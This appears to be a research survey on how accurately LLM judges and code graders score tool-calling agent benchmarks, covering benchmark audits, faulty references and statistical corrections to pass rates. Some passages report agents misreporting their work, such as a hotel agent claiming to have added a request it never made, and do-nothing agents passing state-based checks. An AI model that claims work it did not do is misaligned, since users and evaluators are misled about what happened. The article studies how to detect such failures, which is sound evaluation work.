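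Two features of the experiment make it hard to attribute the additional false negatives to the rule about missing parts. The long prompt also told judges to reject an answer with a critical error in its working, even if the final answer looked plausible, which may have caused many of the rejections. The verdicts treated as correct are also partly circular, because Vaugrante and Hagendorff accepted the majority verdict wherever at least 90% of the 60 judges agreed. People decided only the remaining 47 items. About 125 of the 150 additional false negatives were on items settled by the judges' majority. Some of those rejections may have been justified under the long prompt's stricter standard.

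### What "partial" leaves open

Even a judge that follows the rule perfectly has to decide what counts as a requirement. In AgentJudgeBench, nearly all disagreements between judges involved a half mark, so a vague rule does the most harm at the boundary between a minor fault and no fault. Several situations that require this decision are common with tool calls.

An agent may make extra calls, such as looking up the weather twice or checking a calendar it didn't need. Under PluginEval's definition, a run with extra calls still succeeds as long as the required ones are there. That is reasonable for lookups but not for a second booking. *A measurement substrate for agentic Kubernetes operations* (2026), a test of agents that repair computer clusters, gives a fifth of the score for causing no new faults. OSReward rates side effects on a separate scale, so a run can count as a success even if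 it leaves an unwanted change.

If a hotel search tool defaults to one adult, a call that omits the optional number of adults is wrong for a couple. SynAE's judge isn't given the defaults, so it can't reliably tell whether an omission is an error.

**Repaired mistakes.** An agent might book a restaurant table for 6 pm, notice that the user asked for 7 pm, then cancel and rebook. Under OSReward's prompt, errors along the way don't by themselves mean failure if the final result is correct. Some judges still rejected successful runs because of detours. A repair may be incomplete, though, for instance if the restaurant charges for the cancellation.

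The log may not show whether a call succeeded. *Grounded Checklist Partial Credit for Agent Skill Trajectories* (2026) has the judge give a verdict on each requirement and lets it abstain when the evidence is missing. A prompt that allows only "yes" or "no" has to state which answer to give in that case.

A developer could settle these cases by replacing "Partial correctness = NO" with rules such as these:

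- Answer "yes" only if the calls fulfil every request that the user still has at the end of the conversation.
- Ignore extra calls that only read information. Answer "no" if a call makes a lasting change that the user didn't ask for.
- Accept a missing optional argument if its default fits the request.
- Ignore a failed attempt if later calls corrected it and it left no cost or side effect.
- If the log doesn't show that a requirement was met, answer "no".

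The last rule is meant to favour false negatives, so it is a poor choice if the judge receives only a shortened log. Some of the other rules require tool definitions and results. More detail in the prompt may not help, since GPT-4o did worse in CETBench when the prompt listed the kinds of change to expect.

Separate yes/no checks for each requirement, as hamel.dev proposes, would make a rule about partial correctness unnecessary, but the judge's errors would add up. If the judge has the same TPR and FPR for every element, and all errors are independent, then

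judged strict pass rate = (TPR × a + FPR × (1 − a))ⁿ

If each of ten elements independently has a 95% chance of being correct, the true strict pass rate is 60%. A judge that passes 95% of correct elements and 30% of incorrect ones would report only 42%. A developer could start by checking the tasks that failed on a single requirement.

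## An audit of four tool-calling benchmarks against human verdicts

Several of the experiments above measured judges against code or a reference, which they assumed was correct. *Benchmarking the Benchmarks* (2026) tested that assumption for official benchmark verdicts. Human experts reviewed AI agents' runs on 496 tasks from four benchmarks and decided whether each agent had done what the user asked. They disagreed with the benchmark's official verdict on 92 tasks, or 18.5%.

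### How the four benchmarks grade

Two of the benchmarks grade with code. The Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL) checks single requests by comparing syntax trees. For conversations, it simulates the tools, such as a file system or a trading account, and runs both the agent's calls and the reference calls. According to *Switchcraft* (Agarwal, Namyar and colleagues, 2026), the agent must end each turn in the same state as the reference, and its results must include every result that the reference calls returned. The agent may correct its own mistakes within a turn, but a conversation passes only if every turn does.

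τ²-Bench simulates customer service, with a language model playing the customer. Barres, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *τ²-Bench*, list five kinds of check, from which each task uses a selection. For airline and retail tasks, according to *Reinforcing Real-world Service Agents* (2026), a pass requires that the database ends up as expected and that the agent told the customer all the essential information.

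The other two benchmarks use a judge. Their agents use tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for connecting language models to other software. In *MCP-Atlas* (2026), the judge checks how many of the expected claims the agent's answer covers. In *LiveMCPBench* (Mo, Chen and colleagues, 2025), the judge reads the task, a list of key points that a successful run must satisfy, the agent's calls and the tool descriptions. It then gives a single verdict, success or failure. Like SynAE's validity check, this judge has no reference calls and can't give partial credit.

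### The disagreements

| Benchmark | Grader | Agent | Tasks | Wrong verdicts | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| τ²-Bench, retail | Code | Kimi-K2.6 | 112 | 11 | 9.8% |
| BFCL v4 | Code | MiniMax-M2.7 | 200 | 40 | 20.0% |
| MCP-Atlas | Judge | MiniMax-M2.7 | 89 | 12 | 13.5% |
| LiveMCPBench | Judge | MiniMax-M2.7 | 95 | 29 | 30.5% |

On τ²-Bench, 8 of the 11 wrong verdicts were false negatives and 3 were false positives, so the official pass rate was about 4.5 points too low. The results for the other three benchmarks give only total errors, so the 29 errors on LiveMCPBench could have nearly cancelled out or moved the pass rate by as much as 30 points.

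The 18.5% doesn't estimate how often tool-calling benchmarks in general are wrong. The audit covers every LiveMCPBench task and nearly all of the 115 retail tasks in τ²-Bench, but only part of the other two benchmarks. BFCL's single requests alone number more than 2,000, and Scale AI, which publishes MCP-Atlas, keeps 500 of that benchmark's tasks private. The error rates for these two benchmarks therefore depend on which tasks the auditors picked.

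Each rate also comes from a single agent. A faulty reference usually causes a false negative only when the agent does the task correctly, because an agent that makes a real mistake should fail anyway. A stronger agent may therefore receive more wrong verdicts on the same tasks.

The human verdicts have limits too. The review took 89 hours of annotators' time, or 10.8 minutes per task. If two people reviewed every task, each spent an average of about five minutes on a run that may contain many calls.

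Even so, the result matters for measuring judges, because a judge that agreed with the experts every time would have matched BFCL's code on only 80% of the audited tasks.

### Valid work that code rejects

The auditors looked closely at 50 BFCL conversations, 25 that the code had passed and 25 that it had failed. In 20 of the failures, the final state differed from the reference, and in the other 5 the agent had given an empty response. Some of the 20 were real failures, in which the agent had left out a required action. In others, the states differed only in punctuation or in something irrelevant to the request. The auditors don't say how many of the 20 were real failures.

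Agarwal and colleagues give examples of calls that BFCL's code wrongly rejects. In one, the agent searches for books with the keywords "haunted house" and "mystery", but the reference lists them in the opposite order and the code compares the lists item by item. Another call omits a page number whose default, 0, is the expected value.

To measure how common such errors are, Agarwal and colleagues wrote a more tolerant checker and used it and BFCL's code to grade the same outputs of GPT-5.3-chat. On 2,351 single requests from BFCL, the two programs disagreed about 73 (3.1%), and BFCL's code was stricter in 67 of those. On Confetti, the customer conversations used in *From Text to Voice*, BFCL's code rejected all 506 outputs, while the tolerant checker accepted 53%. The strict rules work reasonably well on the data BFCL's developers wrote them for, but they fail badly elsewhere.

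The 3.1% is much lower than the audit's 20% for BFCL, perhaps partly because the comparison covers only single requests. The two programs also use the same references, so both can make the same mistake when a reference is wrong.

Comparing final states avoids some of these problems but still requires someone to anticipate every acceptable result. In *SABER*, Cuadron, Yu and colleagues (2025) reviewed all the airline and retail tasks in τ-Bench, the predecessor of τ²-Bench. In one task, an agent has to give a reason for cancelling an order. The store's policy allows both "ordered by mistake" and "no longer needed", but only the second matched the reference.

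Some of their other corrections probably changed no verdicts. For example, one allows an agent to cancel two separate orders in either sequence, which a comparison of the final databases should already accept.

### Wrong references

In the audit's main example of a wrong reference, Task 7 of τ²-Bench, a customer wants to cancel two flight reservations and asks what the other upcoming flights cost. Two reservations remain, at $402 and $306, and the agent correctly answers $708. All its actions and the database match the reference. But the code fails the agent because it searches the answer for "1628", a total that includes the flights the customer is cancelling.

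The auditors present this as a retail task, but it is about flights, and one of its reservation numbers appears in the list of airline tasks that Cuadron and colleagues corrected. The audit may have mixed the two domains, which makes its retail error rate less certain.

Cuadron and colleagues found references that break the benchmark's rules. In one retail task, the policy lets a customer exchange an item only for a different version of it, but the reference exchanges an item for itself. An agent that follows the policy would fail.

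Correcting such errors can change which agent scores highest. Cuadron and colleagues ran three agents on the original and corrected airline tasks and averaged three runs for each score.

| Agent | Original tasks | Corrected tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 51.3% | 72.1% |
| Qwen3-Thinking-235B | 49.3% | 58.5% |
| GPT-5 | 45.3% | 78.9% |

GPT-5 went from last place to first, gaining 33.6 points. Better references account for only part of this gain, because Cuadron and colleagues also clarified the instructions for the simulated customers. In 31 of the 50 airline tasks, the original instructions lacked necessary details, such as which of two credit cards to use. Still, the uneven gains show that faulty tasks lower some agents' scores more than others.

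### Corrections to Confetti

Agarwal and colleagues found a similar problem when they prepared Confetti for their own experiments. GPT-5 read each conversation, the available functions and the expected call, and flagged apparent errors. A person then accepted, rejected or edited each suggested correction. After two rounds, they had changed 71 of the 506 expected calls, or 14%.

The most common error was a wrong argument value, with 21 cases. In one, a user asks about a savings account, but the expected call contains the checking account number. Another 14 expected calls used the wrong function, and 7 contained text that didn't match what the user had said. The remaining 29 had an invalid format, a wrong date or time, or faulty reasoning about the conversation. In one of these, a user asks for an appointment at 4:20 pm Eastern time (20:20 UTC), but the expected call books 09:20 UTC.

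They also edited 86 of the conversations, nearly always to add a missing year or month. For example, a user might ask for a flight on December 25 without giving a year, while the expected call specifies 2023. An agent that chose another year, or asked which year the user meant, would have failed. In total, 138 entries needed a change to the expected call, the conversation or both.

A strict comparison repeats every one of these errors. An agent that handled every request sensibly could have failed up to 27% of the entries in the original data. Such errors may also partly explain why judges without a reference passed far more responses than code did in *From Text to Voice*. If the researchers used Confetti's original calls, some of the responses that only the judges accepted were probably correct.

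The true number of errors in Confetti may be higher than 71. The human reviewer saw only the entries that GPT-5 had flagged, so any wrong call that GPT-5 did not flag stayed in the dataset. The corrected calls may also suit GPT models slightly better than others, because a GPT model flagged the calls and proposed the replacements.

### An unchanged database counted as success

Checking the final state can also reward an agent for doing nothing. In the audit's example, Task 10 of τ²-Bench, a customer wants to return two orders. The agent transfers the customer to a human without returning anything, the database stays unchanged, and the code marks the task as passed.

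But this verdict may have been right. The database check passes an unchanged database only if the reference also leaves it unchanged, so whoever wrote the reference either forgot the return or didn't want the agent to make it. Cuadron and colleagues corrected a two-order retail task whose reference returned the items before passing the customer to a human. They removed the return because they reasoned that an agent shouldn't do anything irreversible once the customer is going to a human. If Task 10 is the same task, the agent did what the corrected reference requires.

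ddkang's *AI Agent Benchmarks are Broken* reports that an agent that does nothing passes 38% of the airline tasks in τ-Bench. Many of these tasks test whether the agent refuses a request that the airline's policy forbids, and a correct refusal leaves the database in the same state as a crash. Better references don't solve this. Cuadron and colleagues list corrections to the airline tasks in which four references that had changed the database no longer do, and four that had left it unchanged now require a change.

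Checking what the agent said could distinguish a refusal from inaction. A judge is well suited to this check because an agent can explain a refusal in many ways.

### Credit for work that never happened

Judges can make the opposite mistake and accept a claim that the database contradicts. The auditors list "hallucinated completion" among the failures of judges, along with scoring that considers only the final answer. Microsoft's *How we built ThinkingBox to measure whether agents finish the job* gives the example of a hotel guest who asks for a quiet room. The agent looks up the booking and says it has added the request, but the booking's special-requests field is still empty. A judge that reads only the reply has no reason to answer "no".

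A judge that could see the calls would be able to catch this error, but it would still miss some others. Agarwal and colleagues considered grading single calls with a strong language model instead of code, but rejected the idea partly because the model often accepted calls with slightly wrong argument values.

### 23 runs of the same test

The auditors ran all of LiveMCPBench 23 times with the same set-up. The agent's score ranged from 57.9% (55 of 95 tasks) to 76.8% (73 tasks), with a mean of 69.4% and a standard deviation of 5.4 points.

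The scores could vary for three reasons:

- The agent may solve a task in one run and fail it in the next.
- Before grading, a language model writes a new list of key points for each task, so the same work may face stricter criteria in one run than in another.
- The judge may give different verdicts on the same work, especially in borderline cases.

The auditors repeated all three steps each time, so they can't say how much each contributed. They suggest grading a fixed set of runs repeatedly, both with fixed key points and with new ones, to isolate the grader's contribution.

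The size of the variation offers a further clue. If all tasks vary independently of one another, the standard deviation of the score can't exceed

√(0.694 × 0.306 / 95) = 4.7 points

It reaches this limit only if every task has the same 69.4% chance of passing in each run. The agent probably solves some tasks nearly every time and others almost never, which would make the score more stable. The observed 5.4 points are slightly above the limit, though with 23 runs this could be chance. Alternatively, something such as a temporary outage of an online service may have affected many tasks in the same run.

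A range grows with the number of runs, and 23 runs with a standard deviation of 5.4 points would typically span about 21 points, so the observed range of 18.9 is not unusual. The standard deviation is more useful for comparing agents. If two agents each run once and both scores vary this much, a gap of less than about 15 points could easily be chance. In the original results from Mo and colleagues, 9 of the 12 models are within 14 points of one another.

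But those original results should be more stable than the audit's, because they were graded differently. Mo and colleagues used DeepSeek-V3 as the judge and gave every task a fixed list of human-verified key points. The auditors used the default scorer of OpenBench, a program for running benchmarks. That scorer uses GPT-4.1-mini as the judge and generates new key points, using the human annotations only if generation fails.

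The choice of judge also affects accuracy. Mo and colleagues report that DeepSeek-V3 agreed with people on 79% to 81% of runs, and GPT-4.1 Mini on about 75%. In the audit, the OpenBench scorer agreed with the experts on 69.5%. If the experts passed about as many runs as the scorer did on average, chance would produce 57.5% agreement, and Cohen's kappa would be about 0.28. SynAE's much smaller judge reached a kappa of 0.61, though on simpler and more uniform tasks.

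In tests by Mo and colleagues, most judges agreed with people more often when a model, rather than a person, had written the key points. DeepSeek-V3 was an exception and made the best use of the human-written ones. A developer can get much of the benefit of both approaches by having a model write the key points once, checking them and then keeping them fixed.

### Code and judges as sources of error

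The two benchmarks that use code had a combined error rate of 16%, compared with 22% for the two that use judges. This is weak evidence that code is more accurate, since the tasks differ and the results overlap. The judge in MCP-Atlas had a lower error rate than the code in BFCL, although the small difference could be due to chance.

More importantly, code makes the same error every time it grades the same work, whereas a judge's errors are partly random. Rerunning the benchmark won't remove an error in the code, but once someone finds it, one correction fixes it for every agent. Averaging several runs of the judge reduces the random part of its errors, but doesn't help if the judge consistently accepts agents' false claims.

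Code also takes more work to write, and *MCP-Atlas* argues that this has kept earlier benchmarks that rely on custom checkers below 250 tasks. It also criticises LiveMCPBench for using one overall verdict from a judge, because a wordy answer may score differently from an equally correct short one.

### Letting code decide first

The auditors propose splitting the checks between code and a judge. In their own benchmark, Tool-Veritas, code checks every part of the outcome it can observe, such as the final state, and a judge rules only on qualities that code can't check. They tested the benchmark with six agents on 70 tasks and compared the 420 verdicts with experts' verdicts.

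| Agent | Passed by code | Passed overall | Passed by experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 66 | 66 | 66 |
| MiniMax-M3 | 62 | 62 | 66 |
| GLM-5 | 63 | 62 | 64 |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 61 | 61 | 64 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 58 | 58 | 64 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 38 | 37 | 41 |

The benchmark and the experts agreed on 401 of the 420 verdicts, or 95.5%. All 19 errors were false negatives, which gives a TPR of 94.8% and an FPR of zero. This is a good result, but comparing it with the 81.5% agreement in the audit makes it look more impressive than it is. The experts passed 87% of the runs, so a grader that always answered "yes" would have had 87% agreement.

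The FPR of zero is based on only 55 failed runs. Llama 3.1 8B, by far the weakest agent, produced 29 of them, and its failures may have been unusually easy to detect. Even if the 55 runs were independent, the true FPR could be as high as about 5%.

We can also learn little from these results about the judge's contribution, because it rejected only 2 of the 348 runs that passed the code's checks. At least 17 of the 19 false negatives must therefore have come from the code.

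These errors didn't affect all agents equally. The experts passed MiniMax-M3 as often as Claude Sonnet 4.6, but the benchmark scored MiniMax-M3 four tasks lower. The benchmark also failed GPT-4o-mini on six tasks that the experts would have passed. A benchmark's comparison of two agents can therefore be wrong even when its overall agreement with the experts is high.

The biggest reservation is that the auditors evaluated their own tool. They could choose tasks whose outcomes code can check easily, but had to take the four audited benchmarks as they were. They acknowledge that the tasks and agents differ, and that the results support the design but do not rank it against the other benchmarks. A fairer test would apply the same division of work to tasks from those benchmarks and have outside experts review the verdicts.

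### What the maintainers have fixed

Sierra, which maintains τ-Bench and τ²-Bench, corrected many tasks before the audit appeared at the end of June 2026. systems-analysis.ru's *τ-bench* dates the corrected version, τ³-Bench, to March 2026. Sierra's *τ-Bench* project page lists more than 75 fixes based on the analysis by Cuadron and colleagues, which include removing incorrect expected actions, clarifying ambiguous instructions and correcting impossible requirements. Sierra's announcement, *τ³-Bench*, also credits other contributors, including Anthropic. Since the audit names τ²-Bench and not τ³-Bench, some of the errors it found there may already have been fixed.

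Researchers outside Sierra have removed the faulty tasks instead of correcting them. Princeton HAL warns in *τ-bench (airline, original)* that 24 of the 50 airline tasks have known problems. For a cleaner comparison, its *τ-bench (airline, clean)* keeps only the other 26. This is quicker, but with so few tasks left, each one counts for almost 4 percentage points of an agent's score.

No maintainer of the four benchmarks seems to have replied publicly to the audit itself. The auditors promise to release their records of each run and their corrected graders, and to link to them in the final version of the paper. Until they do, maintainers can't check most of the 92 disagreements. Agarwal and colleagues plan to submit their corrections to Confetti's maintainers and to publish the tool they used, so that others can accept or reject each change.

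## Judges that accept too much, and how to correct a pass rate

Repairing the references and the grading code takes time, and some judges accept work that people reject even when the references are right. A developer who has measured a judge's true positive rate (TPR) and false positive rate (FPR) can correct the pass rate without changing any verdicts. But this correction only works if the judge can tell good work from bad, which many judges can barely do.

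### Fourteen judges of programming feedback

In *Beyond Consensus* (2025), Jain, Ahmed and colleagues had 14 language models write feedback on 366 faulty Python programs by high-school students. Human experts marked the feedback from six of the models as valid or invalid, and all 14 models then judged all of the feedback, including their own. Most judges accepted more than 96% of the valid feedback but rejected less than 25% of the invalid feedback, so their false positive rate (FPR) was above 75%.

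Accuracy did not reveal this because only 453 of the 5,973 items that people had marked were invalid. A judge with a TPR of 96% and an FPR of 75% would judge 90.6% of these items correctly, less than the 92.4% it would get by always answering "valid". Its balanced accuracy, the average of the TPR and 1 − FPR, would be 60.5%, where guessing gives 50%. Collot and colleagues recommend balanced accuracy for choosing a judge. In their 100,000 simulated choices among three judges, it identified in 75.2% of cases the judge that ranked models best, compared with 67.5% for accuracy and 61.7% for F1.

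The pass rate doesn't reveal the problem either. The same judge would pass 94.4% of the feedback, only two points above the true 92.4%. Gemini 2.5 Pro was much better at telling valid feedback from invalid, catching 53.5% of the invalid feedback and accepting 83.8% of the valid. Yet its rates imply a pass rate of about 81%, more than 11 points too low. A developer who picked the judge with the most accurate pass rate on this set would therefore pick one that is worse at telling valid feedback from invalid.

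The prompt required these judges to identify the student's mistakes, compare them with the corrected program and write an analysis before answering "valid" or "invalid". So a judge can be this lenient even when it explains itself, although the experiment doesn't show how the same models would have done without explanations. Missing or mismatched fields in the long format also made 9.7% of the verdicts unusable. A one-word answer would avoid most such failures.

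### Votes, vetoes and a regression

A panel of lenient judges is also lenient. When Jain and colleagues counted feedback as valid if at least 8 of the 14 judges accepted it, the panel caught only 19.2% of the invalid items. A minority veto, which rejects an item if at least four judges call it invalid, caught 30.9% and still accepted 95.5% of the valid items. After they repaired many of the unusable verdicts, the veto's largest error in any of the six pass rates was 2.8 points, compared with 4.8 for the majority vote.

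If 14 judges each caught 25% of the invalid items independently, about 48% of those items would draw at least four objections. The veto did much worse because the judges tend to miss the same items. About a quarter of the invalid items got past every judge, and no voting rule can recover those.

The small error of 2.8 points also depends on how good the feedback was. When 92% of items are valid, the veto's false positives and false negatives nearly cancel out. If 50% were valid, the same error rates would give a judged pass rate of 82%. Jain and colleagues also needed human labels to find that four was the best threshold.

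Their second method is a regression that applies the pass-rate identity to every pair of judge and feedback writer:

judged pass rate = TPR of the judge × p of the writer + FPR of the judge × (1 − p of the writer)

The 14 judges and 14 writers give 196 judged rates, from which the regression estimates 42 unknowns: a TPR and an FPR for each judge and a true share p for each writer. The judged rates alone don't determine these unknowns, because raising every p and adjusting each judge's TPR and FPR to match can leave all 196 predictions unchanged. Human labels for some of the writers remove this ambiguity. Without any labels, the maximum error was 15.8 points. With labels for one writer, the regression matched the best vote, and with labels for five, the error fell to 1.2 points.

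That last figure is less impressive than it sounds. Each test uses five of the six labelled writers for fitting and leaves one for testing, so the "maximum" error is the error for a single writer, averaged over six tests. Ignoring the judges and guessing the average true rate of the other five writers would give an average error of only 2.3 points, because five of the six have true rates between 92.8% and 95.4%. The method also assumes that a judge has the same TPR and FPR for every writer. The veto's results suggest otherwise. With constant rates, it would have overstated GPT-4's pass rate by about five points, more than the reported maximum.

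### An ordering agent whose gate ignored the judge

In *Catching One in Five*, Zhang, Wang and Lei (2026) studied an agent that takes orders in English and Mandarin for a coffee brand in Singapore. Their company, Lumivate, runs the agent in production, but they examined conversations with simulated customers. A judge gave each conversation a pass or fail, with a written reason, for brand voice, personalisation and understanding the customer's intent. It could also note a suspected bug. A separate gate decided whether the conversation passed overall.

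Human reviewers read the full conversations and tool calls. In one batch, they found nine recurring problems, and the automated system had caught two of them. In a batch of 100 conversations, they confirmed 23 defects, but the gate had not failed any of the conversations. The "one in five" in the title is a rough estimate pooled over several batches.

The automated system did best on faults visible in a single reply, such as an invented statistic or an answer in the wrong language. It mostly missed faults that show only across several turns. In one conversation, a customer asks for the total, asks two questions about caffeine, and then says to confirm the order, so the agent has to remember which order that is. In another, a customer mentions a dairy allergy just before confirming a cart that may contain milk.

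These figures are weak evidence of how well the judge can detect faults, because the gate didn't use the judge's scores. The gate failed a conversation only if the agent crashed, didn't respond or broke a fixed rule. In a set of 220 conversations, the judge noted a suspected bug in 125, and 114 of the notes described faults in the cart or the confirmation step. The judge had no suitable category for these, so it filed 113 of them under brand voice. None of the notes caused the gate to fail a conversation.

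Zhang and colleagues propose adding the missing categories and connecting them to the gate. This would probably catch more faults but might block many good conversations. Two people who independently labelled a sample of 80 conversations found defects in 15 (19%) and 9 (11%) of them, while the judge suspected a bug in 57% of the conversations it checked. The gap may partly reflect faults that people missed or differences between the samples, and nobody has measured how many of the judge's notes were false alarms. This judge also wrote reasons and had no rule about partial correctness, so neither experiment tested a strict yes/no prompt like SynAE's.

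### What a lenient judge does to a comparison

Suppose a judge with a TPR of 0.96 and an FPR of 0.75 grades two agents that complete 50% and 70% of their tasks. The pass-rate identity gives

0.96 × 0.50 + 0.75 × 0.50 = 0.855

0.96 × 0.70 + 0.75 × 0.30 = 0.897

The judge makes both agents look good and shrinks the gap between them from 20 points to 4.2. The smaller gap is much harder to tell from chance. For the gap to be twice its standard error, each agent needs about 490 tasks with this judge, compared with 46 with perfect grading.

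### The Rogan–Gladen correction

The identity can be solved for the true pass rate. Collecting the terms with p gives

judged rate = FPR + (TPR − FPR) × p

and therefore

p = (judged rate − FPR) / (TPR − FPR)

Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published this correction in 1978 for medical screening tests, which also miss some cases and flag some healthy people. Applied to the two agents, it recovers the true rates:

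(0.855 − 0.75) / 0.21 = 0.50

(0.897 − 0.75) / 0.21 = 0.70

In practice the developer has only estimates of the three inputs, and dividing by 0.21 multiplies an error in the judged rate by almost five. Errors in the FPR also matter. If the developer measured it as 0.70 instead of 0.75, the first agent's corrected rate would be 60%, and if they measured it as 0.80, it would be 34%.

Lee and colleagues give a formula for the resulting uncertainty. Let n be the number of judged items, j the judged rate, and m₁ and m₀ the numbers of valid and invalid items that people labelled to measure the judge. Then

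variance = [j(1 − j)/n + p² × TPR(1 − TPR)/m₁ + (1 − p)² × FPR(1 − FPR)/m₀] / (TPR − FPR)²

The next table applies the formula to an agent with a true pass rate of 50%, with 1,000 judged items and 100 labelled items of each kind. The TPR is 96% throughout.

| FPR | TPR − FPR | Judged pass rate | Corrected pass rate, 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 0.71 | 60.5% | 50% ± 8 points |
| 50% | 0.46 | 73.0% | 50% ± 13 points |
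| 75% | 0.21 | 85.5% | 50% ± 24 points |
| 90% | 0.06 | 93.0% | anything from 0% to 100% |

Judging more items would hardly help in the third row, since most of the uncertainty comes from the 200 labels. When the TPR equals the FPR, the correction divides by zero. The judged rate is then the same for every agent, so it contains no information about p. This is true of Lumivate's gate, which passed all 100 conversations in the batch, good or bad.

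The correction gives an impossible negative rate if the judged rate is lower than the measured FPR. This happened in *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026), which checks whether recommended items exist in a catalogue. Three of four corrected rates for one catalogue were negative because one of the judge's two error rates was estimated from only three labels.

### Is the judge worth using?

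People could also use the 200 labels on a random sample of the agent's work and count how much of it is valid. At a true rate of 50%, that gives an interval of ±7 points, narrower than any in the table. Lee and colleagues worked out when the corrected judge does better than this direct count. If the judge errs equally often on valid and invalid work, its TPR − FPR must be at least 0.71, even in the most favourable case, with unlimited judged items and a true rate of 50%. None of the seven judges they tested was good enough on Chatbot Arena, a collection of human votes between pairs of answers, but GPT-4.1-mini was good enough on the easier AlpacaEval benchmark.

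The comparison is a little unfair to judges, because the Rogan–Gladen correction uses the labels only to measure error rates. If the labelled items are a random sample of the agent's own work, they also directly estimate how much of it is valid. Prediction-powered inference (PPI) uses both kinds of information. In its simplest form, it takes the judged pass rate and adds the human pass rate minus the judge's pass rate on the labelled sample. If the judge accepts 85% of that sample and people accept 52%, the estimate is 33 points below the judged rate. The calculation doesn't require the TPR or FPR.

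A refined version, PPI++, gives the judge less weight when its verdicts are less informative. With unlimited judged items, it could narrow the ±7 points from 200 labels to about ±4.8 if the judge's FPR is 25%, but only to ±6.6 if it is 75%. The more lenient judge barely helps in this example. *Industrializing Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) found gains between these two on the R-Judge dataset. With 100 labels, its methods narrowed the interval by 16% to 20%, and the interval still contained the true value at the stated rate. An interval based on the judge alone was narrower but missed the true value too often.

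The older correction still has one advantage over simple PPI, because it works even when the labelled set and the set under test contain different shares of valid items, as long as the TPR and FPR are the same in both.

### Limiting the judge's error rates to plausible values

With few labels, the estimates of TPR and FPR can be far off. Shen, Balashankar and colleagues (2026), in *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges*, keep them within limits. Their method estimates p, TPR and FPR together by looking for the values that make the observed counts most probable. With valid work as the positive class, it maximises

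TP × log(p × TPR) + FN × log(p × (1 − TPR)) + FP × log((1 − p) × FPR) + TN × log((1 − p) × (1 − FPR)) + Y × log(j) + N × log(1 − j)

TP, FN, FP and TN are the counts from the items that people labelled. Y and N are the numbers of "yes" and "no" verdicts the judge gave on all other items, and j is the judged rate that the identity predicts from p, TPR and FPR.

Shen and colleagues add a new constraint. They compute a 75% credible interval for each of the judge's rates from the labelled items, and the solution has to stay inside both intervals. For example, if the judge accepted 38 of 50 invalid items, the false positive rate must lie between about 68% and 82%. The intervals narrow automatically as the number of labels grows.

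The constraint reduces random variation but adds a little bias, because the true rate will sometimes lie outside a 75% interval. In tests on toxic comments and unsafe chatbot answers, the method reduced the mean squared error by up to about 9%, which lowers the typical error by only about 5%. A second version first groups items by the judge's confidence and estimates each group separately. It reduced the mean squared error by up to about 30%, with the largest gains when labels were scarce. A verdict-only judge doesn't output its confidence, so a developer would have to get it from the probabilities of the first token.

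### When the error rates come from easier cases

Every correction assumes that the judge errs as often on the new items as on the labelled ones. Suppose a developer measures the FPR with crudely damaged tool calls, like those in SynAE's Invalidation experiment, and finds that the judge accepts only 10% of them. The agent's real mistakes are subtler, and the judge accepts 75% of those. For the agent that completes 50% of its tasks, the correction then gives

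(0.855 − 0.10) / (0.96 − 0.10) = 0.88

This is worse than the uncorrected 85.5%, and the report would now call it corrected.

A correction also distorts the result when the judge's error rates come from harder items than the ones being scored. *Conditional Accuracy Profiles* (2026) measured each judge's error rates on a full test set and used them to correct results on easier parts of it, where the judges made fewer mistakes. The correction overshot because it adjusted for more errors than the judges had made. Larger samples wouldn't have helped, because the error rates would still have come from the wrong mix of items.

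### When the judge treats two systems differently

A judge's errors can also depend on whose work it grades. Ameur, Bouzefrane and Banerjee (2026), in *Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents*, derive what happens when a developer measures TPR and FPR once and reuses them for every agent. If the judge's real rates for a particular agent are TPRₐ and FPRₐ, the corrected pass rate is off by

[p × (TPRₐ − TPR) + (1 − p) × (FPRₐ − FPR)] / (TPR − FPR)

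A difference of a few points in the judge's rates causes a larger error in the corrected pass rate when TPR − FPR is small. For tool calls, run length is one likely cause of such differences. Ameur and colleagues cite an analysis of web agents in which three judges had a TPR of 84% to 88% on the shortest third of runs and 18% to 48% on the longest third. An agent that takes a longer route to its goal would therefore get a corrected pass rate that is too low.

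In their simulation with four agents, the shared correction was off by up to 24.5 points and never ranked the agents correctly in 250 attempts. Having people label a random sample of each agent's runs, and using those labels much as PPI does, kept the average error below 0.3 points for every agent.

*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) shows the same failure with real answers. On biology questions from the MMLU-Pro benchmark, Gemma 3 12B was 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen 2.5 7B. The judge, Mistral Large, was much worse at grading Gemma's answers than Qwen's. Its true positive rate minus its false positive rate (TPR − FPR) was 0.09 for Gemma and 0.38 for Qwen.

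| Method | Gemma minus Qwen, in points | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| True difference | +4.8 | – |
| Judge's verdicts, uncorrected | −12.7 | −17.3 to −7.9 |
| Rogan–Gladen, shared error rates | −33.0 | −49.3 to −19.4 |
| Rogan–Gladen, separate error rates | −0.2 | −63.5 to +52.8 |
| PPI++, separate labels | +14.9 | +5.9 to +23.7 |

With shared rates, the correction divides the judged gap by a single number, so it can enlarge the gap but can't reverse it. Here the judged gap was in the wrong direction, and the correction made it 2.6 times as large. Separate rates removed the bias but left an interval too wide to be useful. PPI++ ranked the better model first, but it overstated the lead, and its interval excludes the true value.

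The interval for the shared correction is far off, but the interval itself doesn't reveal the error because it covers only chance variation in the samples. *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer* (2026) makes a related point about its own corrected comparison, whose interval runs from −14.6 to +19.7 points. More labels would narrow that interval but wouldn't show that the error rates apply to the items under test.

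### A lenient answer key

Graders that don't use a language model can favour one system in the same way. *Which Part of the Context Layer Does the Work?* (Ye, 2026) tested agents that answer questions about payment data by writing SQL queries. One version of the agent could look up documentation when it needed a rule, and another had the whole manual in its prompt. The benchmark's answers are secret, so Ye rebuilt most of them from submissions that the official grader had marked correct.

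Ye later submitted both versions, running on the same model, for official grading. On the hard questions, the rebuilt answers had raised the score by 5.7 points for the version with lookups and 3.0 points for the version with the manual. Ye's scoring code was identical to the official code, so the leniency came from the rebuilt answers. In all 19 disagreements about the version with lookups, the official grader rejected an answer that Ye's grading had accepted.

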